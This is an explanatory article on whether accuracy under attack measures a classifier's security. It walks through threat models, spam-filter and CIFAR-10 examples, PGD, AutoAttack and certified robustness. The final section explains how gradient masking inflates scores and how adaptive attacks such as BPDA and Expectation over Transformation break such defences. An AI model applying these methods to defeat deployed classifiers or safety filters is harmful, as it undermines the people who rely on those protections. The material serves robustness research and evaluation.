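# Adversarial robustness benchmarks and whether accuracy under attack measures a model's security

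## What accuracy under attack is and what it is used to claim

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that a machine-learning model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within stated limits. Researchers also call it robust accuracy or adversarial accuracy. It is the usual measure of how well a model resists deliberate tampering, and many people take it to measure security as well.

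A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph "cat", "truck" or "frog". Developers collect a training set of examples labelled with the right answers, then run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. They then try the model on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. The model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly.

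Clean accuracy estimates how often a model will be right on new inputs drawn in the same way as the test set. An attacker instead searches for inputs that the model gets wrong, and it hardly matters how rare they are if there is a method for finding them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who can work out where the failure lies does not have to rely on chance.

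Image classifiers can lose all or nearly all of their accuracy under attack. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on active learning (training in which a program picks which examples to label), reports finished models that classified at most one of 5,000 attacked images correctly, even though clean accuracy had improved in the same line of experiments.

### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model that has already been trained. For example, a spammer might write "fr3e" for "free" or pad an advertisement with sentences from ordinary office mail. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The same spammer might open a few hundred accounts with a mail provider, send junk to them and mark it all "not spam", hoping that the provider will train the next version of its filter on those labels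 and that the new filter will let undisguised spam through.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates evasion attacks on spam filters to 2004 and poisoning attacks on them to 2008. Evasion became famous through work from 2013 on neural networks that classify images.

Evasion and poisoning attacks happen at different times, so they are tested differently. An evasion test alters one model's inputs many times. A poisoning test requires training a second model on the altered data and comparing it with the first, often on unaltered test inputs. A backdoor attack, the kind of poisoning that takes effect only when an input contains a chosen trigger, requires control of both the training data and the test inputs.

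### The threat model

No model is robust against everything, so an evaluator has to state which attacker the test simulates. This statement, called the threat model, specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that a threat model is needed even when security is not the concern, because without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

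NIST maintains the closest thing to an official vocabulary. The newest version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), is a public draft dated 9 November 2026 and open for comments until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The bulletin announcing the draft (NIST, 2026) describes its focus as attacks on "Agentic SI Systems". "SI" stands for super intelligence and replaces the "AI" of earlier editions; agentic systems take actions as well as giving answers. The headings for describing an attacker are the same as in the 2025 edition, and the definitions below come from that edition.

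The attacker's goal is to violate a security property. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish breaking a system's availability (other users cannot get timely service), violating its integrity (it gives answers that suit the attacker) and compromising privacy (it leaks its training data or its own workings). Robust accuracy concerns integrity, so an attack that makes a model slow and expensive to run, or one that recovers medical records from it, can leave the score unchanged. An attacker who targets integrity may be untargeted, accepting any wrong answer, or targeted, seeking a particular one.

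An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model completely, to black-box, where the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. Gray-box covers cases in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its trained values. White-box attackers are probably rare outside laboratories, but evaluators assume them because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, while the reverse does not follow. Carlini and colleagues also cite a principle from cryptography that it is unreasonable to rely on the workings of a defence staying secret.

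Capability is what the attacker can control or access. The NIST list includes control of some training data, the labels on poisoned examples, the model's parameters, the inputs at test time and the source code, as well as the ability to query the model. For evasion, researchers must also set a limit on how far an input may change, called the perturbation budget and written as epsilon (ε). A common budget for small images is 8/255, which means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8 steps, too little for a person to mistake the picture for something else. For poisoning, the corresponding limit is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls.

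### Four figures from one test set

Suppose a mail provider tests a spam filter on 1,000 messages, and the filter classifies 940 of them correctly. An evaluator then attacks every message and may change at most ten words in each. The attack makes 376 of the 940 correct answers wrong, leaving 564 correct.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940 of 1,000 messages | 94.0% |
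| Robust accuracy | 564 of 1,000 messages | 56.4% |
| Accuracy drop | 94.0 minus 56.4 | 37.6 percentage points |
| Attack success rate, among messages first classified correctly | 376 of 940 messages | 40.0% |

The 60 messages that the filter got wrong from the start count against robust accuracy. This is fair, because an attacker doesn't need to change a message that the filter already gets wrong. The attack success rate and robust accuracy do not add up to 100%, because they have different denominators. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) specifies the full test set for robust accuracy and only the initially correct inputs for the attack success rate. Not everyone follows this convention. Dividing the same 376 successes by all 1,000 messages would give 37.6%, and counting every wrong answer after the attack would give 43.6%. A success rate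 reported without its denominator is therefore close to useless for comparison.

Real figures for image classifiers are close to the invented ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 98 models that their developers had hardened against attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The models averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, a drop of about 34 points. Bunzel measured the effect of hardening on clean accuracy separately, by comparing hardened models with ordinary models of the same or similar design. On CIFAR-10, the hardened models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average.

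### The claim and its conditions

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with popularising the term robust accuracy, and describes reporting it beside clean accuracy as standard practice. Robust accuracy is easily taken as a measure of security. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened image classifiers, ranks its entries by it. Bunzel discusses robust accuracy as something a company would buy, with lost clean accuracy as the "insurance premium". *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) includes resistance to a simple attack as only one component of a "Security Posture Score". Some researchers are more cautious. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison of attacks on images and text that students could repeat, treats the simple defences it tries as partial mitigations and warns against overstating security from limited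 testing.

In its simplest form, the claim is that a model with higher accuracy under attack is more secure. This is partly right, because if two models face the same attack under the same limits, the one that fails less often gives an attacker of that kind fewer openings. But Carlini and colleagues call security a "negative goal", since a defence succeeds only if no attack gets past it, and that is hard to express as a percentage. Jung and Szyller point out that one successful attack cannot refute a robust accuracy of, say, 90%, because the figure already allows for failures on one input in ten.

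The claim holds only if the attack was the strongest available, the limits match those of real attackers, the sample was large enough, and the model's errors are the ones the system's security depends on.

The robust accuracy score depends on both the model and the attacker's skill. Every successful attack reveals a real weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker searched badly, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The instructions for RobustBench's software give an example with 50 images, of which the model classifies 46 correctly. One attack leaves it with 58% robust accuracy, while a better attack on the same images succeeds on 19 of the 46 and leaves 54%. On the RobustBench leaderboard, one model scored 75.28% under the standard suite of attacks and would have ranked first, but a more suitable attack lowered its score to 73.10% and moved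 it to second place.

It is hard to establish which attack is the strongest available. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that inconsistencies between tests can badly distort robustness scores, and describes a benchmark that ranks attack implementations by how close each comes to the best result any attack has found. The simple attack in the clinical score is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step towards a wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues note that the method's inventors never meant it as a strong test, and advise against relying on it alone.

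Real attackers do not keep their changes within a limit of 8/255. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. (The study may undercount sophisticated attackers, because an attack that made the detector confidently wrong would not have been among the uncertain samples.) In another case, according to US prosecutors, a man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service. A wig changes many pixels by a large amount. Carlini and colleagues accept that small-change limits match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails even under those limits will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions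 too. That seems right, and it makes a low score much more informative than a high one.

Scores are more precise when more images are tested. A score of 54% on 50 images is compatible with a true rate of roughly 40% to 68%, whereas with 1,000 images the margin is about 3 points either side. Repeating the run does not substitute for testing more images. *CÆNL* cautions that predictions on the same images are not independent observations, even when researchers pool them across repeated training runs.

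Accuracy under attack is an average, even over a very large sample, but attackers can often choose which input to start from. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the robustness literature, lists as an untested assumption that average robustness approximates worst-case safety, and cites work in which worst-case robustness fell below random guessing while the averages improved. Jung and Szyller tried to bring out weak spots deliberately. They took training images close to the border between two categories, gave them the label from the other side, and trained a hardened model on a set containing 1% of these planted images. An attack within the usual budget restored the original label for 91.10% of the planted images that the model had learned, while attacks on ordinary images succeeded 36.82% of the time. The result illustrates how far a subgroup's robustness can be from the average, although the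 comparison is somewhat lopsided, since it is presumably easier to make a model classify a mislabelled image correctly than to make it misclassify a correctly labelled one.

The remaining condition concerns which errors count. Robust accuracy weighs all errors equally, whereas Vassilev and colleagues tie security to risk, which includes the severity of the outcome. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. In the earlier example, suppose that 400 of the 1,000 messages were spam and 600 were legitimate. The filter caught 370 spam messages before the attack but only 74 under it. The rest of its 56.4% robust accuracy comes from 490 legitimate messages, which spammers have no reason to disguise. A rival filter with the same clean accuracy correctly classifies 200 spam messages and 300 legitimate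 ones under attack, for a robust accuracy of only 50.0%. A provider who went by robust accuracy would choose the first filter, which lets through 326 of the 400 disguised spam messages, over the rival, which lets through 200.

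## How accuracy under evasion attacks is computed

The spam filter's robust accuracy came from counting the messages that survived one particular attack. The formal definition mentions no attack at all. According to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change in an allowed set. Take a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, and a set Δ of allowed changes. The input counts as robust if

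f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ.

A single harmful δ is enough to lose the input. "No change" also belongs to Δ, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is very hard to compute exactly because it depends on every allowed change to each image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number may move up or down by as many as 8 levels, it has 17 possible values, and the count of possible images has nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method avoids running times that grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. Evaluators therefore estimate robust accuracy using attacks, which give an upper bound, and proofs, which give a lower bound.

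### Measuring the size of a change

The allowed set usually contains all changes no larger than ε, so it depends on how one measures size. The most common measure is the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single value. Under this measure, the usual ε of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128.

The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it allows a large change in a few places or a small one in many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of 127 levels in one value or about 2.3 levels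 in all of them.

Neither of these two budgets contains the other. Moving a single value by 127 levels is legal under the L2 budget and far outside the L-infinity one. Moving every value by 8 levels uses up the L-infinity budget exactly, but its L2 length is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A robust accuracy of 70% under one measure therefore can't be set against 55% under the other. (A third measure, L0, counts the changed pixels and ignores how much they change.)

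Researchers choose ε so that the correct label should stay the same throughout the allowed set. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, but some values of ε are plainly too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier claim of 70% accuracy under L-infinity attacks with ε = 0.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so that no classifier can tell the images apart. The claimed 70% could only have come from testing with a weak attack.

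### A linear classifier by hand

Finding the worst case for a linear classifier requires no search. The classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks one of two classes depending on whether the total is above or below zero. The margin is the total's distance from zero on the correct side.

A simple model might multiply three inputs, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, by weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, then add a constant of −0.08. The total is 0.30 − 0.24 + 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.08, and in this example the right answer is "above zero". An attacker who may change each input by up to ε can reduce the total most by lowering the first and third inputs, whose weights are positive, and raising the second, whose weight is negative. The total then falls by 0.5ε + 0.3ε + 0.2ε = ε, so the answer flips once ε exceeds 0.08. With ε = 0.1, the inputs become 0.5, 0.9 and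 0.4, and the total is −0.02.

In general, the margin shrinks by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

worst-case margin = margin − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The exact robust accuracy of a linear model is the share of test inputs whose worst-case margin is positive. Under L2, the Euclidean length of the weight vector replaces the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that length is 0.616, so the same input stays correctly classified under any L2 change smaller than 0.08 / 0.616, or about 0.13.

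*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this calculation to explain why invisible changes can have such large effects. The budget per value stays fixed as images get larger, while the sum of absolute weights grows with the number of values. If a linear model has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, a budget of 8/255 can shift its total by 0.96. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts it by about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out, so a model can be nearly unaffected by noise and still fail under attack. In the paper's test, a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images altered by a quarter of the brightness range.

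### FGSM and PGD

Neural networks are not linear, so an attacker has to search. The attacker uses a loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct class. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. From the gradient of the loss, the attacker can work out whether slightly raising each input value would increase or decrease the loss, and by how much.

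The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if it were linear around the input. It moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

For a two-class linear model, this is exactly the calculation done by hand above. For a network it is an approximation, because the gradient is only accurate close to x, and the right direction may be different eight levels away.

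Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects its course along the way:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region: pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep it between black and white.
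4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and count the input as broken if any run ends in a wrong answer.

Mądry and colleagues set out the problem of finding the model with the smallest worst-case loss. They presented PGD as an attempt to solve the inner half of this problem, which is to find the inputs that maximize a given model's loss. Adversarial training tackles the whole problem by using PGD to find high-loss inputs and training the model on them. The table gives the accuracy of two models they trained this way, one on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

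| Attack on the finished model | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

The models are the same in every row. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have reported a robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 model 10 points higher than 20 steps of PGD gives.

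How far an attack can move an input value depends on both the number of steps and their size. Each value can range from ε below the original to ε above it, a width of 2ε, and a random start may land far from the values that would fool the model. To be able to reach the whole range from any start, the attack needs a step size times number of steps of at least 2ε. Ten steps of ε/100 move a value by at most ε/10, so almost any model would look robust under such an attack.

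The seven-step attack in the table does not quite meet this standard. It used steps of 2 levels, so it could travel 14 levels across a range of 16, and about one value in eight started too far from the opposite end to reach it. With twenty steps, it can travel 40 levels. The added distance probably explains only part of the difference between 50.0% and 45.8%, since more steps also let the attack change direction more times. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses a common current setting, 20 steps of 0.25ε, so its attack can travel 5ε, two and a half times the width of the region.

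An attack must be able to cross the region, but that alone doesn't make it strong. Very large steps make values jump back and forth between the two ends. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares step sizes from ε down to ε/75 over 150 steps, so that even the smallest could just cross the region. For L-infinity attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ε/10 worked best on average, and for L2 attacks ε/4 was best or close to it. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking the number of steps by doubling it. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original number was too small.

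Mądry and colleagues tested how close a well-tuned PGD attack comes to the true worst case by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The result supports the conjecture only to a limited extent, because it comes from a handful of images and their own models, and repeated runs of one method can all miss the same higher-loss perturbations.

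### Minimum-distance attacks

PGD fixes the budget and looks for a wrong answer. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, whatever its size. The best-known one comes from Carlini and Wagner. For an image x and a chosen wrong class t, it searches for the change δ that minimises

size of δ + c × f(x + δ).

The function f measures how far the model is from choosing class t. It equals the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, and it is zero once t has the highest score. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change to the image small and making the model choose t. The attack fails if c is too small, and it changes the image more than necessary if c is too large. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. The attack therefore finds a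 suitable c for each image by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values.

The search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best, so Carlini and Wagner start it from several random points near the image. The search also treats brightness as continuous, but image files store it in whole-number levels, and rounding to those levels can undo a very small change. They therefore count a success only if the model still misclassifies the rounded image.

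The attack produces a distance for each image, and robust accuracy at any budget comes from counting the correctly classified images whose distance exceeds that budget. Suppose a model classifies five test images correctly, and the smallest changes the attack finds that cause an error have L2 sizes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3. At a budget of 0.5, three of the five stay correctly classified, so robust accuracy is 60%. At a budget of 1.0, only one does, so it is 20%. One run therefore covers every budget, whereas PGD has to run again for each. Robust accuracy counts any wrong answer as an error, so it depends on the distance to the easiest wrong class to reach. Carlini and Wagner also report the average distance over random target classes and the distance to the hardest class, both of which make a model look stronger.

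Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f. The best version found changes about a third as large as those from the worst, which was cross-entropy. Most earlier work had used cross-entropy, and standard PGD still does.

### AutoAttack

All these attacks have settings, and an evaluator who chooses them badly will overestimate the model's robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove this choice with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings.

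The first is a version of PGD called Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It begins with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and continues from the best point found so far. The search thus shifts from exploring the region to refining the most promising spot. This attack uses the cross-entropy loss and runs for 100 steps.

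The second is also Auto-PGD, but with a loss designed to fix a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose that a model gives the correct class a score of 5 and the next two classes 3 and 1. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD no longer knows which way to go. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model hides the slope information that attacks follow. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides one gap between scores by another:

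DLR = −(correct class's score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If a model gives the correct class a score of 5 and the next two classes 3 and 1, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Scores of 500, 300 and 100 give the same loss. The loss becomes positive when the model's answer is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

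The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-distance attack. It approximates the border between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface, moves the input towards that surface and repeats. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking has no direct effect on it. It makes random changes to the input, checks the model's scores and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake, using up to 5,000 queries.

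An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. To save time, each attack runs only on the inputs where the previous ones failed. The table shows the accuracy Croce and Hein found under each attack for three models: the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues tested at nearly the same budget, and an MNIST model that Zhang and colleagues trained for provable robustness.

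| Model | None | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 98.38% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% |

On the first model, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same accuracy, but combining all four attacks makes it misclassify 24 more of the 10,000 test images than the best single attack does. The attacks need to differ because one can fail where another succeeds. On the second model, FAB failed on every image, and the attack without gradients caused most of the errors. Averaging the four results would give this model 43%, more than twice its accuracy under all four combined, but a real attacker would use whichever attack worked.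 Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the known faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack, however thorough the search, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Adding attacks, steps or restarts can only lower the measured accuracy.

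*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of PGD failing to find an adversarial image that exists. They ran PGD on a handwritten 8 against a small network for 200 steps with 10 random restarts, at a budget of 0.1, and the network still classified the image as an 8 every time. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same budget that the network classified as a 2.

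AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test without claiming that it is definitive. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model with a random element in its calculations. The model kept 76.63% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, but only 70.59% on adversarial images made using a different, ordinary network. An attack without access to the model's internals should not lower accuracy more than one with full access, if the latter searches well. The 76.63% was therefore too high, and Habibi and colleagues accept that better attacks may reduce accuracy still further.

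### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy approaches the truth from below. It is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that the model's answer is correct and that no change within the budget alters it. An input without a proof may still be robust, so the true robust accuracy is at least this high:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The two bounds are sometimes close. One of Gowal and colleagues' MNIST models made errors on 2.11% of images under PGD at a budget of 0.1, and exact verification showed that at most 2.23% could be attacked successfully. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 97.77% and 97.89%. For Zhang and colleagues' model in the table above, the proven lower bound is 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. The bounds are this close mostly for small networks trained for certification. For other networks, according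 to Croce and colleagues, certification often underestimates robustness by a wide margin, which is why RobustBench reports only upper bounds.

Exact verification in effect checks every case, and Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had made it work beyond moderate-sized networks. Other methods need less computation but prove less. One of these, interval bound propagation, is the method in Gowal and colleagues' paper. It replaces each input value with the range it could occupy under attack and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer. A linear layer combines the ranges as in the hand calculation. With weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and inputs uncertain by ±0.05, the output is uncertain by ±0.05 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = ±0.05. The input is certified if, in the final ranges, the lowest score for the correct class is higher than the highest score for every other class.

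The ranges can be much too wide because the method does not track how values depend on each other. If two units carry the same input and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but the method treats the two values as independent and produces a range twice as wide as the input's. Gowal and colleagues found that training a network on these ranges makes them tighter. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method alone gave a certified accuracy of 31.56%, compared with 32.04% for a much slower verifier.

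Randomized smoothing works on larger networks because it never looks inside them. It builds a new classifier around an existing one. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an L2 distance of

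R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of the distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof uses the fact that moving the image also moves its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is short compared with σ. The winning class can therefore lose votes only gradually. With two classes, its share after a move of length d is at worst Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), so a move of 0.64 can reduce the 90% in the example to 50%, a tie. No larger radius can be guaranteed safe if only the two probabilities are known about the original classifier.

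Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% risk that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one image from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds. Of 500 ImageNet images, they certified 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. The model with the best result at 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 67%, compared with 44% for the model with the best result at 3.0.

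### What a certificate guarantees

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people read too much into these proofs. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same, though papers often present it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It does not show that the answer is right or that nobody has tampered with the input. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same class with a probability of 0.75. This classifier is useless, but with σ = 0.5 and a runner-up at 0.25, the formula above gives every input a certified radius of about 0.34.

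An attacked image can also have a certificate. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the attacked image, within which the classifier is guaranteed to keep giving the wrong answer.

Certified accuracy still works as a test score because Cohen and colleagues count an image only if the certified answer matches its label. A classifier that always gives the same answer would therefore score no better than the share of images in that class. The difficulty arises after deployment, when inputs have no labels and an attacker may already have changed them. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may then amount to "security theater", because operators who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other protections. Certificates could even help attackers who can see them, by showing where adversarial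 examples can't be and so narrowing the search.

A certificate still rules out a family of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. Testing with PGD or AutoAttack can't do this. Cullen and colleagues accept that this improves security, but they expect false confidence to outweigh the benefit. Their argument seems too pessimistic where the attacker's limits are known. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5 in L2, and an image arrives with a certified radius of 0.64. If someone tampered with it, the original is within 0.5 of it and therefore inside the certified region, so the model would have given the original the same answer. The operator can't tell whether the answer is right, but does know that tampering didn't change it, apart from a small statistical risk. If an attack does turn a right answer into a wrong one, the altered image's certified radius must be smaller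 than the distance the attacker moved the image.

This defence depends on the attacker staying within the limit and on the limit using the same distance measure as the certificate. Cullen and colleagues show how much protection can disappear when the measures differ. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.64 covers every change of up to 0.64 / √3072 per value, which is just under 3 brightness levels, while the usual limit is 8. Rotating or shifting an image can change many pixels by large amounts, and the usual certificates are unlikely to cover such changes.

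## Why weak attacks make models look robust

When a defence has no certificate, the evidence for it consists of attacks that failed. PGD and most other standard attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Some defences make this gradient useless, which is called gradient masking. These attacks then fail and robust accuracy looks high, even though the model may be as vulnerable as before.

### How gradient masking works

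Some defences contain a step that has no usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the model. Raising a value from 0.66 to 0.67 changes nothing, since both round to 0.7, so the gradient is zero. Lowering it to 0.64 changes the model's input, because 0.64 rounds to 0.6, but the gradient doesn't show this.

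A graph of the rounding step looks like a staircase, flat on every tread but rising steadily overall. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this to get round such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), computes the model's answer with the real rounding step but computes the gradient as if the staircase were a smooth slope. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. The approximation can't create false successes, though, because an image counts as a success only if the model misclassifies it with the real rounding step in place.

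Defences that use randomness cause a different problem for attackers. A defence by Xie and colleagues enlarges each image from 299 pixels across to a random size of at most 330, then places it at random within a frame of 331, which gives 12,528 possible versions. A gradient computed on one version leads towards a change that works for that version but may fail when the model receives a different one. Xie and colleagues tested an attack on a small, fixed set of versions and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". But an attacker doesn't need to try every version. Athalye and colleagues drew new versions at each step and followed the average gradient, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Averaging tends to cancel out whatever is peculiar to one version and keep what the versions share.

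When a defence is random, an attack has to average over the randomness while it runs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence that blends each input with randomly chosen images. Its developers had run PGD several times and averaged the finished results, most of which were failures, and they reported about 57% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack and used many blends to compute each gradient, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

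A saturated loss can also leave an attack without a gradient, because the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero when a model's scores are very far apart. In a defence by Pang and colleagues, the highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Computing the probabilities means raising e to those powers, and e⁻²⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Dividing the scores by a large constant to avoid the rounding only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. The model converts an image into a list of numbers and picks the class whose fixed reference point is nearest. Tramèr and colleagues then used the distance to a wrong class's reference point as the loss, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

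Long internal loops distort gradients because the gradient through a loop is a product with one factor for each pass. A hundred passes shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size if every factor is 0.9, and multiply it by nearly 14,000 if every factor is 1.1. PixelDefend, a defence that uses a generative model to clean up each image before classifying it, has such a loop. Because the cleaned image closely resembles the original, Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the loop left the image unchanged.

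Some defences have usable gradients, but these describe the loss only in a tiny neighbourhood of the image. Chang Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners Take All to defeat gradient attacks in this way. Each layer of the network keeps its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A minute change to the image alters which values survive, so the loss jumps up and down. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at every step of their attack, which smoothed out the jumps and exposed the overall slope.

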